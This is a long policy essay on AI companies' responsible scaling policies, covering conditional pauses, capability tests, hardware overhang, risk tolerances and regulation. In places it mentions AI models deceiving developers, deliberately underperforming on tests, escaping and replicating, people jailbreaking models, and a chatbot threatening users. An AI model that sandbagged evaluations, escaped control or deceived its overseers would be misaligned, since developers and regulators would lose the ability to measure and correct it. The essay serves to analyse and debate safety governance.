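The strictest conditions in an RSP apply to models that don't exist yet. Hubinger considered this an advantage, because companies and governments are usually much more willing to give up value they might have later than value they have now. The anonymous researcher similarly argued that a conditional pause is easier to introduce because nobody has to stop anything they are already doing.

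This explains well why a company would sign, but it is a poor reason to expect the company to comply. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the future value has become present value, and the company has a working model, customers waiting for it and rivals close behind. GovAI reports that Anthropic abandoned its own pause commitment in February 2026 on the grounds that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not.

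Hubinger answered that early agreements make later ones easier. He rejected the idea that political influence is a fixed stock that campaigners should save for the most important moment. American presidents who get one law through Congress tend to find the next one easier, he argued, and an RSP with acknowledged gaps could likewise be an early success for safety advocates to build on. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because AI companies may lose market share by accepting restrictions, a risk that a president's allies in Congress don't face when they vote for a bill.

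The anonymous researcher preferred a later pause for separate reasons. Waiting would give safety researchers better models to study and society more practice in dealing with misuse. The pause might also last longer, since clearer evidence of danger should strengthen the will to maintain it. The researcher was very uncertain about this, and clearer evidence helps only if it arrives while there is still time to stop.

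### Whether tests would give enough warning

Hubinger distinguished capabilities evaluations, like those ARC Evals ran, from what he called safety evaluations, which test whether a model would ever try to do something dangerous. He thought developers could already test capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but nobody yet knew how to do reliable safety evaluations.

Under Hubinger's plan, as long as models were too weak to take over from humans, developers could rely mostly on showing that they were too weak. For models that might be strong enough, a developer would eventually have to show that it understood the model's internals well enough to rule out deception. Hubinger expected this to require major progress in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. If that progress hadn't come by then, the rule would block scaling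 until it did, and companies would have to move resources into interpretability.

He also thought it mattered fairly little which abilities a developer measured. He expected dangerous abilities to rise together, so a test for one would give warning of the others, and researchers could check whether this was true. In the LessWrong discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, a commenter objected that the tests might break this link. A company that needs to pass a test has a reason to suppress the particular ability it measures, which makes the score a weaker guide to the others.

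The AI researcher David Krueger strongly disagreed that capabilities evaluations were reliable. He pointed out that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, and that a model connected to tools and other software may be able to do much more than it could alone. A developer testing a model before release therefore has to anticipate what all its later users might get it to do. Hubinger conceded that his statement had probably been too strong, but he still thought the problem was manageable because the gains from such techniques were, at that time, generally small compared with the gains from scaling. A developer could also test whether a model could correct its own mistakes, which would make outside tools far more effective. If it could, the developer could keep the model mostly in-house or give it only to a few partners whose tools the developer could examine.

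That would reduce the danger from surprising uses, but the company would lose most of the model's customers. It also wouldn't help if someone stole the weights.

Christiano put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He regarded the tests as rough and preliminary, but he thought Anthropic had set the threshold low enough to allow for that.

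The anonymous researcher also relied on a wide margin, suggesting a pause once an agent passed 10 of ARC Evals' 12 tasks. This rule could fail if a model escaped before anyone released it or deliberately did badly on the tests. The researcher expected both to be extremely difficult, probably beyond a human in the model's position, and so thought there was a negligible chance of a model doing either before it could pass ten tasks. Agents in 2023 could complete only the easiest tasks, so the rule would have allowed a good deal more scaling. Once an agent reached the threshold, regulators would keep testing the strongest models, because better techniques might make an old model dangerous. They would also need the power to withdraw a model already in use, which would rule out publishing its weights.

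Another LessWrong commenter thought that building a model and then testing it was the wrong order for the worst case, since a sufficiently capable model could kill everyone before its developer had written up the results. Someone who thinks the next generation is likely to do this would consider any test of a finished model too late. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if the next generation posed a substantial risk of human extinction.

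He was right that the models of the following years didn't cause a catastrophe. But the tests proved less informative than the endorsers had hoped. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that ARC Evals' original language had overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about risks.

### From company promises to law

None of the endorsers thought voluntary policies would be enough. Christiano expected some companies to refuse them and others to go without proper oversight. He thought the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. Karnofsky wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

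They expected the policies to bring that regulation closer. Hubinger thought governments were good at handling cases where 80% of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the other 20% is charging ahead recklessly. The obvious solution is to make the standard compulsory. Christiano added that published policies show regulators what is already feasible and give critics something definite to attack, since named thresholds are much easier to criticize than a promise to be careful.

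The endorsers offered little evidence for this premise. Christiano said that he was no expert on regulation, that he was relying partly on his impression of what policy specialists believed, and that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. The anonymous researcher had heard anecdotes of good rules that began as company practice, citing the American securities industry's self-regulator, FINRA, but had not done "even a shallow dive" into the subject. Hubinger had seen more progress from approaching companies first. His experience is relevant, but he worked at such a company himself.

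An obvious danger was that governments would treat the policies as sufficient. Karnofsky answered that if there was strong political support for tougher rules, legislators would treat whatever the industry had already accepted as a minimum. Without that support, he argued, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be much better than nothing. The policies might also weaken the demand for tougher rules, but he did not think this likely enough to outweigh the benefits. Critics soon accused RSP supporters of encouraging that outcome.

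Regulation was always essential to Hubinger's plan, but by 2026 he had concluded, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that RSPs were extremely unlikely to lead to it.

### How a partial pause could backfire

Campaigners who asked for a global pause might get something much weaker, and Karnofsky listed several ways this could happen. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A government might restrict large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and collect hardware. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that following them was voluntary in practice, in which case the most worried people would leave AI development while the least worried carried on.

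Christiano had similar doubts about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. Such a pause might push development into countries with laxer rules, and if chip production continued, progress might be faster once the pause ended. He called the effect on global catastrophic risk ambiguous.

The anonymous researcher also argued that better algorithms could erode a pause. A ban on models "more powerful than GPT-4" sets a fixed limit on computation, but better algorithms let developers do more with less. The researcher supposed, for illustration, that the resources needed to build a world-ending system fall by a factor of a little more than three each year. After four years, regulators would have to set the limit at a hundredth of its original level to give the same protection. By then, far more companies would be able to reach that limit, and one of them might ignore the law.

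These are arguments against particular pauses, and Karnofsky did not oppose all partial ones. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it and the implicit intention was to wait for a scientifically convincing way to limit the risks. He would have welcomed it even with weak enforcement at first, no international agreement and no limits on hardware, because it would send a strong signal to other countries. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if it was badly enforced and the next president was likely to cancel it, though he had little confidence in either judgment.

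### The doubts about stockpiled hardware

The worry about faster progress after a pause is known as hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how far leading laboratories could rapidly increase capability, mainly through larger training runs, if they chose to and no rule forbade it. Suppose the computation that chips deliver per dollar doubles every two years. After a five-year pause, a company with an unchanged budget could pay for a training run nearly six times as large as before. If it did so at once, society would get several years of progress in one jump, and safety researchers would have little time to study intermediate models.

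This would happen only if chips kept improving at the old rate while their most eager buyers were not allowed to use them fully. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research and supporting software, as well as the number of people entering the field. These take years to rebuild. So the jump would be smaller and slower than the simple calculation suggests, and the pause would still have bought time.

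*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, from two collections covering about 150 cases. The researcher looked for steady progress, an outside interruption, and then a rapid return to the old trend thanks to better components. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 with the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and from 1963 jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly within two years. Even so, the record didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Land speed racing was also a hobby for a few enthusiasts, and a richer field might have put jet engines into cars much sooner.

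AI Impacts suggested that examples are lacking partly because governments seldom lift temporary bans completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference the following year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules remain tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and talented staff may also leave a field that looks likely to face more restrictions.

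Historical precedents are a limited guide to AI. A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI might be computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts still considered an overhang plausible but not the default outcome, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. The possibility of an overhang is a reason to include hardware in a pause, as Karnofsky wanted, but a weak reason to reject pausing altogether.

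This also counts against conditional pauses, because chips would accumulate during any halt, including one that starts when a model fails a test. The anonymous researcher acknowledged this but thought the effect would be smaller, because progress would have slowed by then and wider support would make the pause easier to enforce everywhere.

Some AI companies had defended fast development by arguing that if developers always used most of the available computing power, there would be no stockpile of hardware and progress would stay gradual. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Altman gave this reason in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. In early 2024 he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's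 *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. His conduct suggests that the argument did not guide OpenAI's decisions, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Christiano's tenfold estimate

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. Applied to Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90%, that would lower the risk of extinction to between 1% and 9%.

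To achieve this, the policies would have to prevent nine out of ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Each time, the tests would have to give a warning, developers and governments would have to act on it, and the pause would have to last until the safeguards were adequate. If these three steps are independent and equally reliable, each must work about 97% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, the policies prevent only about half of the catastrophes, and a 10% risk falls to roughly 5%.

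The reduction in risk also depends on which developers adopt a policy. If those responsible for a fifth of the risk never do, even flawless policies at all the others can reduce total risk by at most a factor of five.

When a commenter called the tenfold figure wild, Christiano explained that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI, with export controls on countries that stayed out. He believed this would take significantly less political will than a global moratorium, though he accepted that people could dispute that. He also imagined that the safety effort during the pause would produce perhaps a thousand times the output of a low-effort approach, because a huge industry would be waiting for permission to continue.

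The estimate is for a world that adopts very good policies. If the chance of that is 20%, and the risk is 1% with such policies and 10% without them, the overall risk is 8.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%). Christiano said his main concern was whether developers would adopt good policies and implement them effectively.

Others who liked RSPs were less optimistic. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* agreed with most of Christiano's views but thought a fivefold reduction in risk was more achievable, and didn't expect RSPs to lower the risk to 1%. The commenter who had called the figure wild came to favor a reduction of about 1.25 times, which would lower a 10% risk to 8%. These are all personal judgments, with no model or data for choosing among them.

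The tenfold reduction also applied only to some dangers. Christiano had separately estimated a 15% chance that humanity would go badly wrong in some other way during a period of rapid technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. When a commenter asked whether RSPs would reduce that risk, he said he didn't think so, and that very few AI policies would. The commenter replied that a pause would at least give people time to take such problems seriously. Christiano doubted that the extra preparation would amount to much.

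Christiano acknowledged the remaining 1% risk of extinction, writing that it would be reasonable to complain that a private company causing it was not "responsible". A LessWrong commenter calculated that a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, and argued that nobody could confidently put the risk of each tenfold increase in scale below 1%. Christiano also wrote that a more pessimistic person might think a risk of 10% or more would remain even if every developer had a very good policy.

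He therefore wondered whether "responsible scaling policy" was the right name. He liked that companies would have to defend an explicit claim to be responsible, but he worried that the word would give a false sense of security. He thought it mattered more which capabilities would require which safeguards, how a developer would measure those capabilities, and what it would do if the safeguards were late.

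### Who decides when a pause ends

Hubinger argued that anyone who wanted a pause presumably had some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask for that condition to go into an RSP. If they had no such condition, they wanted a permanent stop, which he sympathized with but considered unrealistic for now. He thought the best route even to a permanent stop was an RSP with requirements that were essentially impossible to meet.

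He was largely right as a matter of logic, because an unconditional pause is equivalent to a conditional one whose trigger has already been reached. A campaigner could ask for an RSP that treats GPT-4 as the limit and forbids anything larger until independent scientists agree that it is safe. The participant in the dialogue on RSPs thought that convincing evidence from interpretability was quite unlikely within five years. If so, requiring such evidence would be close to a ban in practice.

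The condition is hard to write down. One LessWrong commenter proposed resuming when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build human-level AI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter said that nobody could yet turn that into a test, and that a call for a pause therefore had to remain vague. Hubinger's plan had the same gap. He wanted policies to contain "an explicitly empty hole" where the safety tests for potentially uncontrollable models would go, and hoped researchers would have developed those tests by the time anyone needed them. Both sides were waiting for the same science, but they disagreed about whether companies should keep scaling in the meantime.

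Hubinger had claimed that nobody liked or was advocating for the open letter's six-month pause. Another commenter defended it and said that the moratorium should continue until there were RSPs acceptable to many countries. The commenter accepted that the conditions for ending a pause might look very much like an RSP, but wanted to pause first and agree on the conditions afterwards.

The most substantial reply came within a day from a commenter called aaguirre, almost certainly Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. He wrote that the letter had asked for a pause because companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of any particular capability. He argued that the pause should therefore end only when somebody had demonstrated that the risk was gone, and that nobody should presume this would happen. It might not be possible,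 he added, to make the next generation of systems safe.

This reading goes somewhat beyond the letter's headline request for "at least" six months, but it fits its demand for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It puts the burden of proof on developers. Suppose a company tests a new model and the experts can't agree on whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A capability trigger would let the company continue unless its policy counts an unclear result as a warning, whereas Aguirre's rule would require it to stop because it hasn't shown that the model is safe.

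Aguirre also objected to letting companies judge for themselves when it is safe to proceed. The competitive pressure that drives scaling also discourages a company from pausing and, if it does pause, encourages it to resume as soon as possible. He wanted developers to prove safety to regulators or other outside bodies before they proceeded.

Hubinger's proposals only partly answered this objection. He asked companies to commit to effective tests, for instance by using an external auditor, and wanted governments to make RSPs mandatory and stronger. An auditor can check a test result but cannot stop a company from rewriting its policy, so until governments acted, the company would still decide when to resume.

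A reviewer who returned to *RSPs are pauses done right* at the start of 2025 thought the title was wrong about voluntary responsible scaling policies (RSPs) but could be roughly right about RSPs enforced through international regulation. Hubinger replied that his post had emphasized government action about as strongly as it could. The reviewer agreed that it had emphasized regulation pretty strongly, but still thought the title implied a conclusion that wasn't quite right.

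## The objection that the policies set no acceptable level of risk

Aguirre wanted developers to prove that their models were safe. Other dangerous industries have long had procedures for something close to that. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, published on October 25, 2023, Simeon Campos, who posts as simeon_c, complained that RSPs ignored those procedures and left out core parts of basic risk management. He had spent several months studying safety standards, mostly in nuclear power, and about ten months helping European and international bodies write standards for AI. He liked the policies' tests, safety margins and threat modeling, but wanted to move them into an ordinary risk management framework.

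In such a framework an organization has to show that its risks are below an acceptable level, so not knowing the risks counts against it. Campos wrote that engineers could show that a nuclear plant had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large-scale catastrophe, largely because they understood how reactors work and fail. Nobody could do the same for GPT-5, which did not yet exist. He also treated small failures as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and developers could not stop people from persuading models to ignore their restrictions. Both problems showed that the systems didn't work as their developers intended.

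### Six steps from other industries

Campos described a procedure that most industries share, though the names and the rigor vary:

1. Decide how much risk to accept, in terms of both likelihood and severity.
2. Identify everything that could go wrong, using systematic methods.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and compare it with the accepted level.
4. Change the project until every risk is within that level.
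5. Monitor the risks while the project runs, and check that nothing major is missing from the list.
6. Report the plan and its results, especially to the people who would bear the harm.

A developer may repeat steps three and four. If it finds a model too risky, it could cut off the model's internet access or narrow the tasks the model performs, then estimate the risk again. Dangerous-capability evaluations, the main instrument of an RSP, are used in step five. Campos thought that they were useful for checking whether an earlier estimate still held, but that they could not replace the estimate.

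He then compared ARC Evals' five components with ISO 31000, a set of general risk management guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization.

| ARC Evals' component | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk, and what kind, the organization may take | Any likelihood, and so any argument that a model below the limit is safe |
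| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of each risk and of the controls on it, then comparison with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including dangerous combinations of capabilities |
| Response | Treatment plans, with reasons, resources and deadlines | A level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before a model is already in use |

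Anthropic's ASL-3 security rules are an example of the third row. They aimed only to make it expensive for states to steal a model, and Campos thought they left a significant chance that Russia or China would do so. He wanted to know what would follow from such a theft, but the policy gave no estimate.

ISO 31000 is an undemanding standard. Campos acknowledged that most people working on European standards considered it weak and that medical device specialists considered it extremely weak. He also overstated its effect when he wrote that it ensures safeguards bring risks below acceptable levels. An organization following it chooses its own criteria, and the options in the passage he quoted include increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, so a company could follow the guidelines and accept a very high level of risk. But it would have to specify that level, and others could then object to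 it.

### An ability is not a probability

Campos asked why ARC Evals had set its sample limit for bioweapons at a model that could help most people with a life sciences degree, and whether a model that helped only 10% of them would be fine. He wrote that nobody could tell without an accepted level of risk.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that ten million people have such degrees and that one in a million of them would attempt an attack in a given year. One company's model can help 40% of these graduates, which is below the limit, and anyone can use it, so the expected number of attempts it can help with is four a year. A second company's model can help 60%, which is over the limit, but only 10,000 vetted graduates have access. Even if the vetting catches no attackers, the expected number is 0.006 a year, which makes the first model more than 600 times as dangerous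 even though it passes the test.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the same point in general terms in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They called capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. They added that a threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict as well as too lax.

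Campos contrasted this with limits on core damage, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to have a theoretical frequency of no more than one such accident in 10,000 years. American utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best operating plants achieve about one in a million. In a country with 100 reactors, the regulator's limit amounts to one accident a century, and the best plants' figure to one in 10,000 years. Because the limit is explicit, people can argue about whether one accident a century is tolerable.

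The corresponding word in Anthropic's first policy was "unlikely". The policy said an ASL-3 model did not itself threaten to escape and replicate, because it was unlikely to be able to survive in the real world and unlikely to overcome even simple security measures. Campos pointed out that it makes a huge difference whether this means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Suppose five companies each run one such model for ten years, with the same independent chance of an escape each year. If that yearly chance is 1 in 10, at least one escape is almost certain. At 1 in 100, the chance of at least one escape is about 40%, and at 1 in 1,000, about 5%.

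Anthropic's sentence contains two unlikely conditions, both of which a model would have to meet. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100. They probably aren't independent, which would make the combined chance higher, because a model clever enough to break out is also more likely to be clever enough to survive. Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000, and he called 1 in 100 alarmingly high.

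He had informally asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. He reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%, given how poorly people could then measure capabilities. He didn't say how many people he had asked or how they had reached their figures, and people who worry about AI were probably overrepresented. The estimates are also hard to check afterwards, because even a 5% annual risk leaves a 95% chance of no extinction in a given year.

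In Campos's improved version, an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate the annual chance that each of five countries, including China and Russia, would steal an ASL-3 model. It would then estimate the chance that a stolen model would leak, or that somebody would use it for bioweapons or large cyberattacks. The method and most of the results would be public. He thought five people could build a solid first version of his whole approach in six months.

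### The white knight clause

Campos coined the name "white knight clause", which critics have since used for the flexibility clause that excuses a developer from its own limits when rivals seem more dangerous. He asked whether any company would not see itself as the good one. He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would all say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say that spreading AI widely prevents a concentration of power. If every developer considers itself responsible, they can all use the clause, and the commitment to stop binds none of them.

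Campos doubted that having to justify the decision to the board, employees and state authorities would deter a company much. He argued that the clause would matter only where governments had failed to control reckless developers, and that such governments were unlikely to control this company either. He also thought a company had no right to decide to increase catastrophic risk for everyone else, and he was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

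He may have underestimated how damaging it is for a company to tell its own staff that its product is dangerous. But he was right that no one can use the clause to distinguish careful companies from careless ones when each company judges its own case.

Similar provisions have since spread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, a risk management group founded by Campos, who co-wrote the paper. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own addition to the risk would then be small. Meta's limit applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Google DeepMind's second framework had no provision of this kind, but its third allowed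 the company to consider how much risk a release would add relative to competitors.

This added amount is called marginal risk, and it depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers using inconsistent baselines. If the baseline includes rivals' models, five companies can each add one percentage point of risk and call it small, while the total rises by five points. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to. Anthropic saw the problem in 2023, when it left other companies' language models out of its misuse comparisons.

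The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make their conduct depend on what competitors do. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter and is not neutral, but on this point events have largely gone as Campos feared.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger found the critique frustrating. In a comment on Campos's post, he agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient but said he didn't think that was the real disagreement. For him, the important question was whether putting RSPs into law early would make better regulation easier to pass later, and he thought it would. He supposed that Campos disagreed because Campos expected advanced AI to arrive before anyone could revise the rules. Hubinger considered that unlikely because he expected repeated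 opportunities to legislate as AI became more important to the economy.

Campos, replying as simeon_c, said that he had criticized ARC Evals' principles as well as the first policies. He argued that the proposal would be impossible to criticize if supporters could answer every objection by promising to change even the principles. He asked for evidence that any field had substantially improved a safety framework within five years. Aviation and nuclear power had taken decades, he said, and their rules had tightened after accidents. European standards bodies normally took at least five years to update a standard. He expected policymakers to leave a bad rule alone once it looked good enough to the people with influence over it.

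Neither Campos nor Hubinger had much evidence about AI. Governments used the policies sooner than Campos's examples would suggest. By the end of 2025, both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law, SB 53, relied on companies' safety frameworks. This somewhat supports Hubinger's view, although he later lost confidence that RSPs would lead to the regulation he wanted.

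The content of the frameworks is better evidence for Campos. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and both frameworks became vaguer in places. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by an example, AI that doubled the pace of AI progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version replaced this with a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Neither company gave a clear justification for its changes, though there may be good reasons for them.

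### Whether anyone could estimate the risk in 2023

One commenter told Campos that it would be nice to know how to do what he asked, but nobody did. The commenter said experts could set a minimum level of risk by listing the ways they understood a system might go wrong, but couldn't account for the ways they hadn't thought of. The commenter also argued that wrong numbers were much worse than vague words, because a long technical procedure would imply that somebody could measure the risk.

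Campos agreed that experts could not put an upper bound on the risk, and he expected the first estimates to be overconfident. He cited as a precedent WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of reactor accidents, done when nuclear engineers also had little data about disasters. He said that the field had learned from repeated failures that its estimates were too confident. The precedent is awkward because he had criticized RSPs for relying on improvements that other industries made only after accidents. He proposed having forecasters predict smaller incidents, so that they would discover their errors with less harm, and checking the numbers against other kinds of safety analysis.

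Writing eight months later, Koessler and colleagues thought that AI risk estimates were still too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. Developers had few past incidents to learn from and a poor understanding of why models fail. The relevant information was also split between companies, which knew what their models could do, and governments, which had the intelligence about possible attackers. And a company that may proceed only if its risk estimate is low has an incentive to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to split an attack into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and to ask separate assessors about each.

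They recommended a compromise in which a company would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level and use those as its thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would still depend mainly on capability tests. But they considered regulators the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level, and other industries share no common figure that could be copied. One survey they cited found that the accepted frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people varied from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

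In 2023 a panel could have estimated the risk numerically, but probably not reliably enough to justify approving a model. The estimate might still have been useful. Suppose the panel had put the annual risk of a catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. No regulator could calibrate safeguards to a range that wide, but the public would have learned that the developer could not rule out a risk of 1 in 20, which the word "unlikely" doesn't convey.

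The commenter thought Campos's rule implied an immediate stop to all frontier development, because nobody could demonstrate acceptable risk. Campos replied that work on narrower systems could continue, but he thought the risk would be too high to scale general-purpose language models by more than about another 10,000-fold. He also wrote that laboratories were not allies on this question, since a real assessment would probably show that they should stop. A rule that treats uncertainty as a reason to stop is much less neutral than a capability trigger, and companies would have been harder to persuade to adopt it.

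### Numbers and grades in 2025 and 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these by capabilities instead of estimates of risk, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found capability thresholds to be the most common approach in company frameworks. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still listed the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of the frameworks.

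Some companies now put figures on severity. Set beside older industries' limits, theirs have a gap where the probability should be:

| Who set the limit | Harm | Probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation regulator | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear regulator | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
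| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | No figure |

Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies defined its risk tolerance by combining severity with probability. None specified a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to apply it to particular scenarios.

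SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and others, so the scores measure how closely companies follow the approach he favors and can't independently confirm that the approach is right. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly.

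The most informative result may be that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on governance, which includes risk officers, audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and auditors, so AI companies could borrow much of this now, yet seven of the 12 frameworks had nothing on internal audits of AI risk. Estimating the risk may require methods that nobody has developed, which partly excuses the companies. It doesn't excuse the missing tolerances, because a company can say what probability of disaster it would accept before it knows how to estimate that probability.

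The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct. For its summer 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the institute placed Google DeepMind above Meta, perhaps because SaferAI assessed only the commitments in the companies' frameworks. Both found the thresholds too vague. The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and told OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable.

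The vagueness now has legal consequences in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company had exceeded a stated probability or skipped a scheduled test, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

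## The charge that the policies made continued scaling respectable

Campos objected to the policies' contents. Other critics thought that even a well-written policy could do harm, because people who heard that there was a responsible way to keep scaling would be less likely to demand a stop. Their charge combines several independent claims. They argued that the name implied that scaling would continue, and that the phrase "middle ground" made a moratorium look extreme. They accused supporters of hiding their real preference for a pause. They also expected governments to adopt the policies in place of stricter rules.

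Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Karnofsky's post, also explained why respectability might matter so much. He argued that a public moral backlash could do almost everything regulation could, by stigmatizing AI researchers, funders and suppliers until the industry shut down, perhaps for decades. The commenter kokotajlod replied that the AI companies were already too powerful for this to slow them much. Miller disagreed, comparing the industry's few thousand people and few tens of billions of dollars with the world's eight billion people and $360 trillion in assets. If Miller was right, the word "responsible" would undermine his strategy by weakening the stigma it depended on, though the word mattered less if the companies could ignore public disapproval anyway.

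### The name and the middle ground

The name "responsible scaling" suggests that scaling will continue and that the only question is how. Aguirre proposed "controlled scaling" or "safety-first scaling" instead, though both have the same defect. Campos wrote that if the risk of catastrophe was 1%, the right name would be "catastrophic scaling". Another commenter granted that the policies might be more responsible than the default, but said this didn't by itself make them responsible. Christiano also had doubts about the word, so this part of the charge was hardly disputed. But ARC Evals' proposal allowed for an indefinite pause, which the name doesn't convey, and nobody identified an official or voter whom the name had misled.

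The phrase "middle ground" was more contentious, partly because of how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the alternatives. He discussed the company's policy on The Logan Bartlett Show, in the episode *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, released on October 6, 2023. He said that people at one extreme wanted to build and release things as fast as possible. People at the other extreme found the technology really scary, and he had some sympathy with them. The most extreme version of their view was to stop building it, indefinitely or for a specified period, and he said "that extreme position doesn’t make much sense to me either".

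Critics soon quoted this as proof that companies were using RSPs to push the moratorium to the edge of the debate. They were right about Amodei's wording, which covers even the six-month pause in the March letter. But he also called building as fast as possible extreme, and the word "either" implies that he rejected it. In a later interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he still opposed a pause, but his reason was that "it's just not possible". A supporter of RSPs can make that objection about feasibility without implying that wanting a pause is unreasonable.

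Karnofsky had called RSPs a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. One reader answered that compromise is not always the best response to disagreement, and that if someone wants to kill you, you don't negotiate over how many limbs they may take. The reader thought this was not far from the real situation, since Amodei himself put the chance of a massive catastrophe or human extinction at 10% to 25%. On this view, calling RSPs a "middle ground" implies that continued racing is a sensible option. Karnofsky replied that, other things being equal, being a compromise counts in a policy's favor because more people can unite behind it, but that this doesn't settle the matter.

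Campos also asked how RSPs were a compromise with people who disagreed with Karnofsky, given that people more worried than him had strongly opposed them. Another reader suggested that Karnofsky meant only people less worried than he was, and Karnofsky confirmed this. He thought that, as things stood, compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. Campos replied that someone could equally call global limits on computing power a compromise with everyone, with a footnote excluding anyone less worried than they were.

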